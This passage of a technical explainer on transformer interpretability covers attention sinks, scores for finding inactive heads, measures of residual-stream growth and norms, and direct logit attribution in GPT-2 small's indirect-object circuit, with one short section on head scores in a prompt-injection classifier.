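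$$\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}B,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $c$ is any constant. Putting this into the first equation cancels $B$ and leaves a multiple of $\mathbf{1}$, which raises all logits equally and so changes no probability. The start token's vector thus offsets what the other tokens add, and the higher its attention score, the shorter the vector can be. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's finding that first-token vectors in Llama-3.1-8B tend to point away from those of later tokens fits this result. (The stopping condition holds for any $\alpha$, so it doesn't by itself require a strong sink, but the trained models ended up with one.)

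If the sum-to-one rule causes the sink, removing the rule should remove the sink. Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, so all the weights can be zero at once. The model still learned the task, but it put no attention on the start token, and that token's value vector did not shrink.

Their evidence from full-sized models is more limited. In Llama 2-7B, they found a head in layer 16 that attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code from GitHub. Zeroing it made the model much worse at predicting the code but had little effect on the Wikipedia text. This is good evidence for that head, and it means that a list of inactive heads compiled from prose may be wrong for code. They also followed OLMo-7B through its training. In layer 24, attention to the first token and to periods quickly rose above 90%, and the value vectors of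 these tokens became much shorter than the others. They measured the vectors after the output projection, so the lengths reflect how much each token can add to the residual stream. But all of these OLMo measurements come from one short prompt about summer and winter.

### Finding inactive heads by zeroing them

A model should be able to do without a head on inputs where that head is dormant. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to compare ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, starting with six scores. The scores that use output norms take the norm of $r$, the weighted average of value vectors before the output projection.

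| Score | A head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | it is high |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | it is low (a few tokens get most of the weight) |
| Norm of the first token's value vector | it is low |
| Average norm of all value vectors | it is low |
| Output norm at the last token | it is low |
| Average output norm | it is low |

Each score also has a relative version, which divides it by the average for the heads in the same layer. For head $h$ in a layer of $H$ heads and a text of $N$ tokens, the relative average output norm is

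$$\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert r_i^{h} \rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert r_i^{h'} \rVert}.$$

A value of 0.1 means the head's output is on average a tenth as long as is usual in its layer. Dividing by the layer's usual length accounts for differences between layers.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each score, they chose thresholds that would flag about 5%, 10% and so on up to 30% of a model's heads. They flagged heads separately for each question and set those heads to zero while the model answered it, so a head could be zeroed on one question and left alone on the next. For each score, they report the largest share of heads, averaged over questions, that they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

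| Model | Weight on first token | Best other score | Which score that was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% | Relative average output norm |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% | Relative average output norm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% | Relative average output norm |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% | (not named) |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% | |

On average, they could zero 12.2% of heads, compared with 4.6% when they chose heads by attention to the first token. This comparison favours the other scores somewhat, because the 12.2% uses whichever of eleven scores did best in each model, picked on the same questions. The four OLMo-2 models, which are versions of one another, also widen the gap. Without them, the averages are 10.3% and 5.9%. But the relative average output norm was the best score in eight of the 14 models, and the weight on the first token was best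 in three, so the advantage doesn't depend only on having many scores to choose from.

The difference arises partly because the sink isn't always the first token. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2 uses two sinks. A score based only on attention to the first token misses heads that attend to a sink elsewhere, but their outputs have small norms wherever the sink is. In Qwen2.5-14B, where the first token is the sink, the attention weight on it worked best. Position can't fully explain the difference, though, because Llama-3.1-8B also uses the first token, and the output norm still found twice as many removable heads as the first-token weight did.

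Another problem is that the threshold for first-token attention can be very low and varies between datasets. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to count a head as inactive if it gave the first token an average weight of only 0.077. Such a head may send over 90% of its attention elsewhere, which helps explain why zeroing it does harm. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the threshold for the same 15% was 0.265. The thresholds for the relative output norm were much steadier, at 0.457 and 0.435.

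A head just under the 0.457 threshold has an output nearly half as long as the average for its layer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can answer these questions without the flagged heads, but not that those heads write nothing. The share of flagged heads also depends on the task. With the best score for each model, it was 21.4% on PIQA and 14.5% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. And since the flagged heads change from question to question, the 12.2% is not a fixed set of heads that could be deleted.

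Heads with strong sinks can still be good candidates for permanent removal. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, zeroed individual heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and found that removing those with the most attention on the first token hardly affected MMLU accuracy. Zeroing heads with little attention on the first token lowered accuracy in some cases and made no difference in others. This pattern was clearest in deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing heads that attended strongly to the first token sometimes lowered accuracy.

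Sok and colleagues then removed many of these heads at once. In Gemma-3-4B, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, MMLU accuracy fell only from 59.7% to 59.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, at a ratio of 25%, it fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. Two methods that choose what to remove based on the size of weights and activations did worse, leaving accuracy at 34.4% and 22.9%. Sok and colleagues conclude that attention patterns are a better guide than magnitudes. But neither of the other methods ranks heads by output norm, so this doesn't contradict the results of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

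### Norms before and after the output projection

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure $r$ rather than the head's write, $w = W_O r$, because the output matrix adds the heads' vectors together in one space, where they can cancel. But the norm of $r$ doesn't reflect cancellation between heads either, so this is not a reason to prefer $r$.

They also ran the test with the norm of $w$, on three models. The table gives the share of heads they could zero on MMLU using the relative average output norm.

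| Model | Norm before projection | Norm after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.97% | 9.88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.29% | 5.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.54% | 9.04% |
| Average | 8.60% | 8.29% |

The averages are close, and neither norm did better in all three models. Setting $r$ to zero also sets $w$ to zero, so the two versions remove a flagged head in the same way and differ only in which heads they flag. They may have flagged different heads even though their totals are similar.

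The two norms can rank the same texts in opposite orders. Suppose a head's $r$ has two entries, and its output matrix triples the first and divides the second by ten. On one text, $r$ is (0, 4) and the head writes (0, 0.4). On another, $r$ is (1, 0) and the head writes (3, 0). The head's output is four times as long on the first text before the projection, but 7.5 times as long on the second text after it. Someone who looked only at $r$ would wrongly conclude that the head is more active on the first text.

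This can't happen when $r$ is zero, because then $w$ is zero too. The two norms therefore agree on heads whose output is zero, but they can disagree on heads with short, nonzero outputs, which a threshold near 0.457 also flags. If all the output matrices in a layer stretched every vector by the same factor, dividing by the layer's average would cancel that factor. The norms can still disagree because the amount of stretching differs between heads and between directions within a head.

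### Averages and maxima over tokens

A head has a separate output at every token, and each of these scores combines those outputs into one number. How a score combines them can determine whether the head looks inactive.

Suppose head A writes a vector of length 10 at two of a text's 100 tokens and nothing at the rest, while head B writes a vector of length 0.5 at every token. Their average norms are 0.2 and 0.5. If the layer's average is 0.6, their relative scores are 0.33 and 0.83, so a threshold of 0.457 flags A but not B. Yet A wrote the two longest vectors, and if the model relies on them, zeroing A throughout the text significantly harms its performance. The head in Guo and colleagues' artificial task also writes large vectors only at certain trigger tokens, but those triggers are common characters. If they were rarer, the head's average norm would be lower, but the model would need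 the head just as much whenever a trigger appeared.

The last-token score instead uses only the token where the model gives its answer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared this score with the average output norm on Llama-3.1-8B, using thresholds that flagged about a tenth of the heads. Both scores flagged 58% of the heads that either one flagged, the largest overlap between any two scores. But a head can write almost nothing at the last token and still matter, because later heads may have read what it wrote at earlier tokens.

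Averages also depend on the length of the text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as three texts grew to 512 tokens. The share of heads with a low relative output norm fluctuated while the texts were short and then settled. The share with a high attention weight on the first token kept falling, as each new token added another position the heads could attend to.

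The maximum picks out a head like A, but text length affects it too. In a model that reads from left to right, adding tokens to the end of a text doesn't change what the heads wrote at earlier tokens, so the maximum can stay the same or rise but never fall. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *CircuitLens* when they chose mathematics problems for training a language model. They picked 46 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B because zeroing them hurt predictions on hard problems more than on trivial ones. For each new problem, they took the highest output norm over the tokens for each of these heads and averaged the 46 maxima. They chose the maximum so that routine wording would not dilute the signal.

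The score correlated with problem length at 0.568. Chen and colleagues fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of the length and subtracted its predictions, which reduced the correlation to 0.013. This changed which problems scored highest. Of the problems in either the top tenth by score or the longest tenth, 29% were in both groups before the correction and 6% were after it. Longer problems may really need more from these heads, and the correction would remove that part of the signal too.

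A head's average output norm may correlate strongly with a property of the text even if the head contributes little to how the model processes that property. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* selected heads whose average output norm had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a text's story-likeness. If these heads help the model process stories, then by the paper's reasoning removing them should raise its prediction error more on story-like texts. The correlation between story-likeness and the rise in error was −0.01 in GPT-2 small, 0.13 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. For MLP neurons chosen in the same way, it was between 0.65 and 0.84. Only 2, 3 and 28 heads met the criterion in the three models, compared with thousands of neurons, so removing the heads was less likely to have a strong effect.

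### Sinks with values of ordinary size

So far, heavy attention to a sink has gone with a short output. This depends on the sink's value vector being short. If a sink receives a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

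Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. It holds because the other tokens together can cancel at most a length of $\epsilon V$. If a head gives the sink a weight of 0.9, the other tokens' vectors have length 1 and the output has length 0.05, then the sink's vector can be no longer than about 0.17. If the sink's vector instead has length 1, the head must write a vector of length at least 0.8.

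Fesser and colleagues call this second kind a broadcast sink, because it adds nearly the same vector at every position that attends to it. They looked for both kinds in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. In one large model, DINOv2-G, the sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. In deeper layers, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and the heads wrote in almost the same direction at every position.

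They then changed the sinks' value vectors to test how the model used them. For sinks with short vectors, setting the vector to zero made little difference, while replacing it with an ordinary token's vector disrupted the model's later representations. For broadcast sinks, setting the vector to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the head's average sink vector, or with the sink vector from another image, changed much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's vector. These heads therefore seem to add something close to a constant, which the model relies on but which contains little information about the particular image. Zero and mean ablation would give different results for such a head, as for any nearly constant write, and a score based on attention to sinks would classify it as inactive even though its output is long.

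Language models can have such sinks too. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models that take both images and text. In four of them, a few image tokens in one layer received 29–77% of the attention that went to the image but supplied only 3–16% of the length of the attention output. When Zhang and colleagues changed these tokens' keys so that the tokens no longer attracted attention, the attention went back to the sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

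The Gemma 4 models were different. Most of their layers use a sliding window, so a token can attend only to a limited number of the tokens before it. When a large image sits between them, a question at the end of the prompt can't attend to the sink near the beginning. Instead, a few image tokens receive 63–81% of the attention to the image, and their value vectors, which are of ordinary size, dominate the layer's attention output. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fit inside the window, between a third and a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text.

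Changing the keys also altered Gemma 4's predictions more than those of the four other models, but it barely reduced the attention on the sinks. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the largest share of attention on any one image token fell only from 0.15 to 0.13. The altered predictions are therefore weak evidence that the model uses what these sinks contain. The length of the sinks' value vectors is better evidence that they write something.

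## Comparing heads across layers when the residual stream grows

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divided each head's output norm by the average for its layer. This works for comparing heads within a layer, but not across layers, because the normalized values average one in every layer, however little the layer adds to the residual stream. Raw norms aren't comparable across layers either, because an output with a given norm matters less when the residual stream's norm is larger.

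Most current language models are "pre-norm", which means they normalize only the copy of the stream that each attention block or MLP reads. Ignoring learned gains, RMSNorm gives this copy a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, so a copy with 4,096 entries has a length of 64. Suppose a head adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 50. In the next block's normalized copy, this write has a length of about 13. If the stream has a length of 500, the same write has a length of only 1.3 in the copy. The write turns the shorter stream by about 11 degrees and the longer one by about 1 degree. This difference in angle matters because, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, a pre-norm block's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale.

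### Growth in GPT-2

Addition alone causes some of the growth. If 100 blocks each add a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream, the stream ends up with a length of about 10, and the next write of length 1 is about 10% as long as the stream. If all the vectors point the same way, the stream ends up with a length of about 100, and the next write is about 1% as long.

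GPT-2's stream grows faster than this. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and recorded the stream's norm at each layer. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, multiplying it by almost five. In GPT-2 small, the growth rate increased with depth. They left the first position out of these averages because its norm rises sharply in the early layers and falls again near the end.

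Writes of constant length can't produce exponential growth. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer must add a vector 4.5% as long as the stream if the vector points in the same direction, or about 30% as long if it is perpendicular. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs of both attention and MLPs got longer with depth, although attention fell behind after about layer 30. The heads' combined matrices $W_O W_V$ also grew, at about the same rate as the attention output. This suggests that later heads write longer vectors because of their weights rather than the text. Ranking GPT-2 XL's heads by raw norm would therefore favour later heads, regardless of what they do.

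Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the stream grows because each block receives only the normalized stream as input, which makes it hard to compute how long a vector must be to cancel an earlier one. It is easier to outweigh the earlier vector with a longer one. In the discussion under their post, they said they had evidence for how the stream grows but only a guess about why. In some models from EleutherAI, a research group, the stream shrank in the last layers instead.

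*LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the growth well known and lists several redesigns meant to contain it. One of them multiplies the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l+1}$. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) finds stream norms up to 120 times larger in ordinary models than in its own redesign.

### Relative norms in Llama 3.1 70B

If later writes grew as fast as the stream, they would keep their relative size. Csordás, Manning and Potts tested this on Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. With $h$ for the stream entering a layer, $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output, they measured

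$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \frac{\lVert m \rVert}{\lVert h + a \rVert}, \qquad \frac{\lVert a + m \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

The MLP's denominator includes $a$ because the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it. On ten school mathematics problems, the ratios stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model and dropped sharply around the middle. The drop was largest for attention, and the ratios rose again only in the last few layers.

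Csordás and his co-authors also measured the cosine between each output and the residual stream it is added to. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the layers just after it, and mostly negative through the rest of the first half. It turned positive around the middle, where the relative norms dropped. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing features, a positive one as strengthening them, and zero as adding new ones. They warn that the cosine misses new features when a layer adds and erases at the same time. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32, which looks like erasure. But the layer removes only 1 from the first entry, a tenth of its value, and adds 3 to the second.

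To test whether the later layers matter less, they skipped one layer at a time and measured the relative change in what each layer after it added. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the outputs of the layers after it much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's predictions about as much. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones, skipping layers in the second half made hardly any difference, apart from a few at the very top. So the second half mostly refines the prediction at the current token, and later tokens use little of what it writes.

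A small relative norm therefore doesn't mean a write is unimportant. Ranking by relative norm would put many late heads near the bottom. That may be right for studying what later tokens use, but wrong for studying what determines the next token. These experiments also skip whole layers, so they don't show which heads within a layer matter.

Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed much the same pattern as the 70B model, but in Qwen 3 14B the later layers' relative contributions declined less, and in Qwen 3 32B the late layers contributed more than the early ones.

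It may also vary between prompts. Csordás and his co-authors found no sign that Llama used more of its depth for harder problems. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* They gave models short stories about families that ended just before a word such as "grandson", so that the answer was always a single token, and applied the logit lens at each layer. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer emerged several layers earlier when the chain of relations was short. The earlier study averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which may have hidden such differences. Averaging relative norms could also hide them.

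### Three denominators

One can divide the length of a single head's write by the length of the stream before the write, the layer's whole attention output, or the final stream. The table compares two invented heads, P in layer 5 and Q in layer 60.

| Divide by | Head P | Head Q | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 12 | Q |
| Stream before the write | 4/40 = 0.10 | 12/300 = 0.04 | P |
| Layer's attention output | 4/20 = 0.20 | 12/24 = 0.50 | Q |
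| Final stream | 4/400 = 0.01 | 12/400 = 0.03 | Q |

Dividing the length of a head's write by the length of the stream just before it estimates how much the head changes what the next block reads. P ranks first by this measure because it writes to a much shorter stream. As the stream grows, P's write becomes a smaller fraction of it, falling to 4/300, or 1.3%, by layer 60. To judge how much of P's write a particular later head can read, one should divide by the length of the stream where that head reads it.

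Dividing by the length of the layer's attention output is better for finding which heads contribute most to that output, but it makes a head's score depend on the other heads in its layer. If the other heads in Q's layer wrote more, so that the layer's attention output had a length of 80 instead of 24, Q's ratio would fall to 0.15 and P would rank first, even though neither head's write had changed. The ratio can also exceed one. If one head writes (12, 0) and another writes (−11, 0), their sum is (1, 0), and the first head has a ratio of 12.

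The final stream is the same for all heads at a given position, so dividing by its length leaves the order of the raw norms unchanged. The order can change if each write is first projected onto the final stream. If P's write has a cosine of 0.6 with the final stream and Q's has a cosine of 0.1, their projection shares are 0.006 and 0.003, so P ranks above Q. Dividing by the final stream's length is useful for questions about the output, since the unembedding is applied to the final stream. But it doesn't account for what the layers in between did with a write.

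Ratios have one advantage over raw norms, which is that they don't depend on the overall scale of the residual stream. If we multiply the embedding and everything the layers write by ten, every raw norm becomes ten times larger, but all three ratios stay the same. The model also makes the same predictions, because each normalization divides the factor out (apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero). Raw norms are therefore hard to compare between models.

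### A few very large coordinates

All these ratios use Euclidean norms, which a few unusually large entries can dominate, as Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà objected. If a stream has 4,096 entries of size 1, its norm is 64. Changing one entry to 1,000 raises the norm to about 1,002. A head that adds 0.1 to every entry writes a vector with norm 6.4, which is 10% of the original stream's norm but 0.6% of the changed stream's. Summing absolute values instead gives 10% and 8%.

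Real models have such entries. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine between two tokens' vectors into one term for each coordinate. They found that one to five coordinates dominated the cosine in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. When they removed three of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's last layer, the cosines computed from the rest explained only 23% of the variance in the original cosines. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), a single coordinate holds 41% of GPT-2's variance, and two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996.

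Large values keep appearing in particular coordinates of the residual stream, so in practice its axes do have special meaning, contrary to what Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah acknowledged this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) and provisionally attributed it to the training algorithm, Adam, which adjusts its step size separately for each dimension.

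In newer models, the largest values occur at only a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks, mainly MLPs, write enormous values into a few coordinates at these tokens. The values stay in the stream until late blocks cancel them by writing roughly opposite values. In between, the other blocks' writes to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Nearly every head in the middle of the model therefore seems to do nothing at these tokens when its write is measured against the stream at that layer. The same writes look much bigger when measured against the final stream, because the large values are gone by then.

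One such token can distort an average over a whole text. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 5 at each of 100 tokens, and the stream has a length of 50 at 99 of them and 5,000 at the other. Averaging the ratios computed at each token gives 0.099. Dividing the average write length by the average stream length gives 0.050, about half as much, because of that single token.

It doesn't follow that one should leave large coordinates out of the stream's length, because normalization includes them. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives how much a large coordinate of size $A$ shrinks the others in the normalized vector. If $E$ is the sum of the other coordinates' squares, they shrink by a factor of about

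$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + A^2/E}}.$$

In the example above, $A$ is 1,000 and $E$ is 4,095, so the factor is 0.064. The next block receives only about a sixteenth as much of the other coordinates as it would without the large one. In the video models, erasing the large coordinate strengthened the blocks' writes at the selected tokens, and amplifying it weakened them.

The norm of a head's write exaggerates the head's importance if most of the write lies in a coordinate that later layers hardly use. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. In the final layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect.

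One recommendation is standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's average over many tokens and divides by its standard deviation. The division is easy to apply to heads because if we divide every write by the same standard deviations, the writes still add up to the rescaled stream. The subtraction is harder because each head contributes part of the average.

A write can also matter without affecting the output directly. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) examines the 5% of directions that the unembedding of Llama 2 13B amplifies least. An early MLP adds a very long vector to the first token's stream, almost entirely in these directions, so direct logit attribution would give it a small score relative to its length. Yet removing these directions from the first token's stream made the model's predictions much worse, because heads need this vector to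 use the token as an attention sink.

### Gains and rescaled weights

One can fold normalization's learned gains into any matrix that reads the stream, just as one does with the unembedding in direct logit attribution. If $\gamma$ is the vector of gains, $s$ is the root mean square of the stream and $W$ is the matrix, then

$$W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x}{s}\right) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\frac{x}{s}.$$

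Cancedda and Sun et al. both fold the gains into the matrix. This changes the norms of the normalized vector and the matrix, but the model still computes the same function and each head's write stays the same. Heimersheim and Turner folded the gains before measuring $W_O W_V$, so some of the growth they found in the weights may come from the gains.

Folding can also hide a difference between tokens, because RMSNorm without gains gives every token's vector the same length. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) measures the length after the gains in Qwen3-4B and finds one layer where the gains amplify the first token's vector much more than the others. The MLP in that layer then turns that vector into one of the enormous vectors described above. Measuring the length with the gains folded away would miss the amplification by the gains.

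Gains can also reverse which of two writes is longer. For example, suppose two heads write (1, 0) and (0, 3), and a later block has gains of 2 and 0.1. The second write is three times as long in the stream, but after the gains are applied, the two lengths are in the ratio 2 to 0.3. Each block has its own gains, so a write's length after gains depends on which block reads it.

The norm before the output projection has a further ambiguity. As noted earlier, rescaling $W_V$ against $W_O$ changes this norm but not the write, and the same holds for much more than a change of scale. For any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size,

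$$(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V .$$

The head's vector before projection becomes $Mr$ instead of $r$, and its attention and its write don't change. With a suitable $M$, one can make the norm of any nonzero $r$ as large or small as one likes. (Where several heads share one value matrix, as in Llama 2 70B, one has to adjust all their output matrices to match.)

One choice of $M$ makes the two norms equal. The standard QR decomposition splits $W_O$ into $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by $Q$ doesn't change lengths, so $\lVert Rr \rVert = \lVert W_O r \rVert = \lVert w \rVert$. Alternatively, one can use

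$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = r^\top (W_O^\top W_O)\, r .$$

The matrix in brackets is only 64 × 64 for a typical head, and you compute it once per head. You can therefore get the exact norm of the write without forming the full vector, even if your program exposes only $r$.

### Multiplying size by direction

Even a well-chosen norm doesn't show which answer a head favours. The combined score from *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, whose ablation tests the first section described, tries to include both. For head $h$ in layer $k$, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) compute

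$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the projection of the head's write onto the difference between the vectors for "injection" and "benign". $C$ is the head's ALTI share of its layer's attention output. $\alpha$, the layer's weight, is how much its attention output changes the stream, divided by the total for all layers. Like any score relative to a layer, $C$ alone omits the differences between layers, and multiplying by $\alpha$ restores them.

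The score counts size more than once, because $\Delta$ is already larger for a longer write and multiplying it by two measures of contribution favours long writes again. The scores also no longer add up to the logit difference, as the values of $\Delta$ do if one ignores normalization and includes the terms that don't come from heads.

ALTI also sets negative values to zero. Suppose the three heads in the first section's example, which write (0, 6), (2, 0) and (1, −5), are all in one layer. Their writes sum to (3, 1). Only the second head's write is closer to this sum than the origin is, so that head gets the whole share. For the logit difference with direction (1, −1), the three projections are −6, 2 and 6. The combined score discards the two largest in magnitude and keeps only the 2.

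Bouger and colleagues also acknowledge that they project writes from every layer directly onto the final decision, although later layers may represent the same information differently. Most of their highest-scoring heads are in the last two of the 12 layers, where this difference matters least.

Their classifier, a version of DeBERTa, is also not the best test of whether $\alpha$ corrects for a growing stream, because it normalizes the stream after each addition, as BERT does. *SiameseNorm* (2026) explains that this keeps the stream's scale under control.

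The first section gave the ablation results as counts of missed attacks. The table gives them as drops in F1 from the intact classifier's score of about 0.912.

| Prompts used to choose the heads | Combined score | Logit projection only | Contribution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected attacks | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Correctly passed benign prompts | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

No criterion came first in both rows. Averaged over the two rows, the loss was 0.0115 for the combined score, 0.012 for the logit projection and 0.008 for contribution alone. The combined score therefore did better on average than contribution alone, but not better than the logit projection.

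## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small: what direct logit attribution finds and misses

One can also check logit projections against a detailed account of what a model's heads do. The best-known account is of GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject. A simple rule that solves the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. Researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI), and Adhikari's two-head transformer learned a minimal version of it.

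Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. For each sentence, they subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, so words other than the two names had much of the remaining probability. This may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is only 79.7%.

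### Finding the heads that write the name

DLA splits the logit difference among the heads. The model makes its prediction at the last position, here the word "to", so we take each head's write $w^h$ at that position and compute

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot w^h}{s},$$

where $s$ is the frozen scale. We then average over many sentences, using each sentence's own two names, and sort the heads.

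*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* did this on GPT-2 small. Layer 9 had the largest positive total, the early layers contributed little, and layers 10 and 11 had negative totals. A few heads accounted for most of this. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 pushed the output towards the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 pushed it away. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth of 12 layers.)

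Wang and colleagues had measured the heads' direct effects with a different method, path patching, and identified the same four heads plus head 10.0, which favours the correct name. Head 10.0 can't be seen in the layer totals because the total for layer 10 is negative.

The scores don't show how a head comes to favour a name, so Wang and colleagues examined the heads' attention. The three positive heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more attention they gave to either name, the larger the projection of what they wrote to the residual stream onto that name's unembedding vector (correlation above 0.81). These projections leave out the final normalization.

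Wang and colleagues then tested whether the three heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, computed what each head would write if it attended only to that position, and converted this write into logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They call these heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which they call negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of their writes reversed, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

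### The heads that steer the name movers

A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so its contribution depends on its attention. Suppose a name mover raises each name's logit by five times its attention weight on that name. With a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", it contributes 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to the logit difference. With a weight of 0.35 on each, it contributes nothing to the difference. The 2.5 therefore depends entirely on the heads that steer the name mover's attention, but direct logit attribution assigns all of it to the name mover.

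Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find such heads. This method changes what one head passes to a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or an input to later heads. They pair each sentence with one that has three unrelated names, so no name repeats, and then proceed as follows.

1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the chosen head its output from the other sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and normalization respond. Record what arrives at the receiver.
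3. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond. The change in the logit difference measures the effect of that route.

When the final residual stream is the receiver, this gives the direct effects mentioned above. They differ slightly from the direct effect defined in the first section because they include any change the head causes in later MLPs. DLA also leaves out those changes.

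Four other heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) stood out when the name movers' queries were the receiver. At the last position, they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their output reduces the name movers' attention to the first "John", so Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. None of the four had a large direct effect.

Wang and colleagues measured the total effect of all four heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences and then running the rest of the model as usual. The alterations changed which name was repeated, the position of its first occurrence, or both. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

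| Identity of the repeated name | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped with the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When both position and identity information are swapped, the model favors the wrong name almost as strongly as it originally favored the right one. The results fit a sum in which position contributes ±2.31 and identity contributes 0.99, 0 or −0.99, with an average error of 7% of the original difference. So the information that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers is mostly about which position to avoid, and less about which name.

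The position information comes from earlier heads that write at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John", and others, which are induction heads, attend to the word after it. DLA at the last position doesn't include these writes, because they are in a different position's residual stream and reach the last position only if a later head carries them there. Yet when Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones that carried altered position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads.

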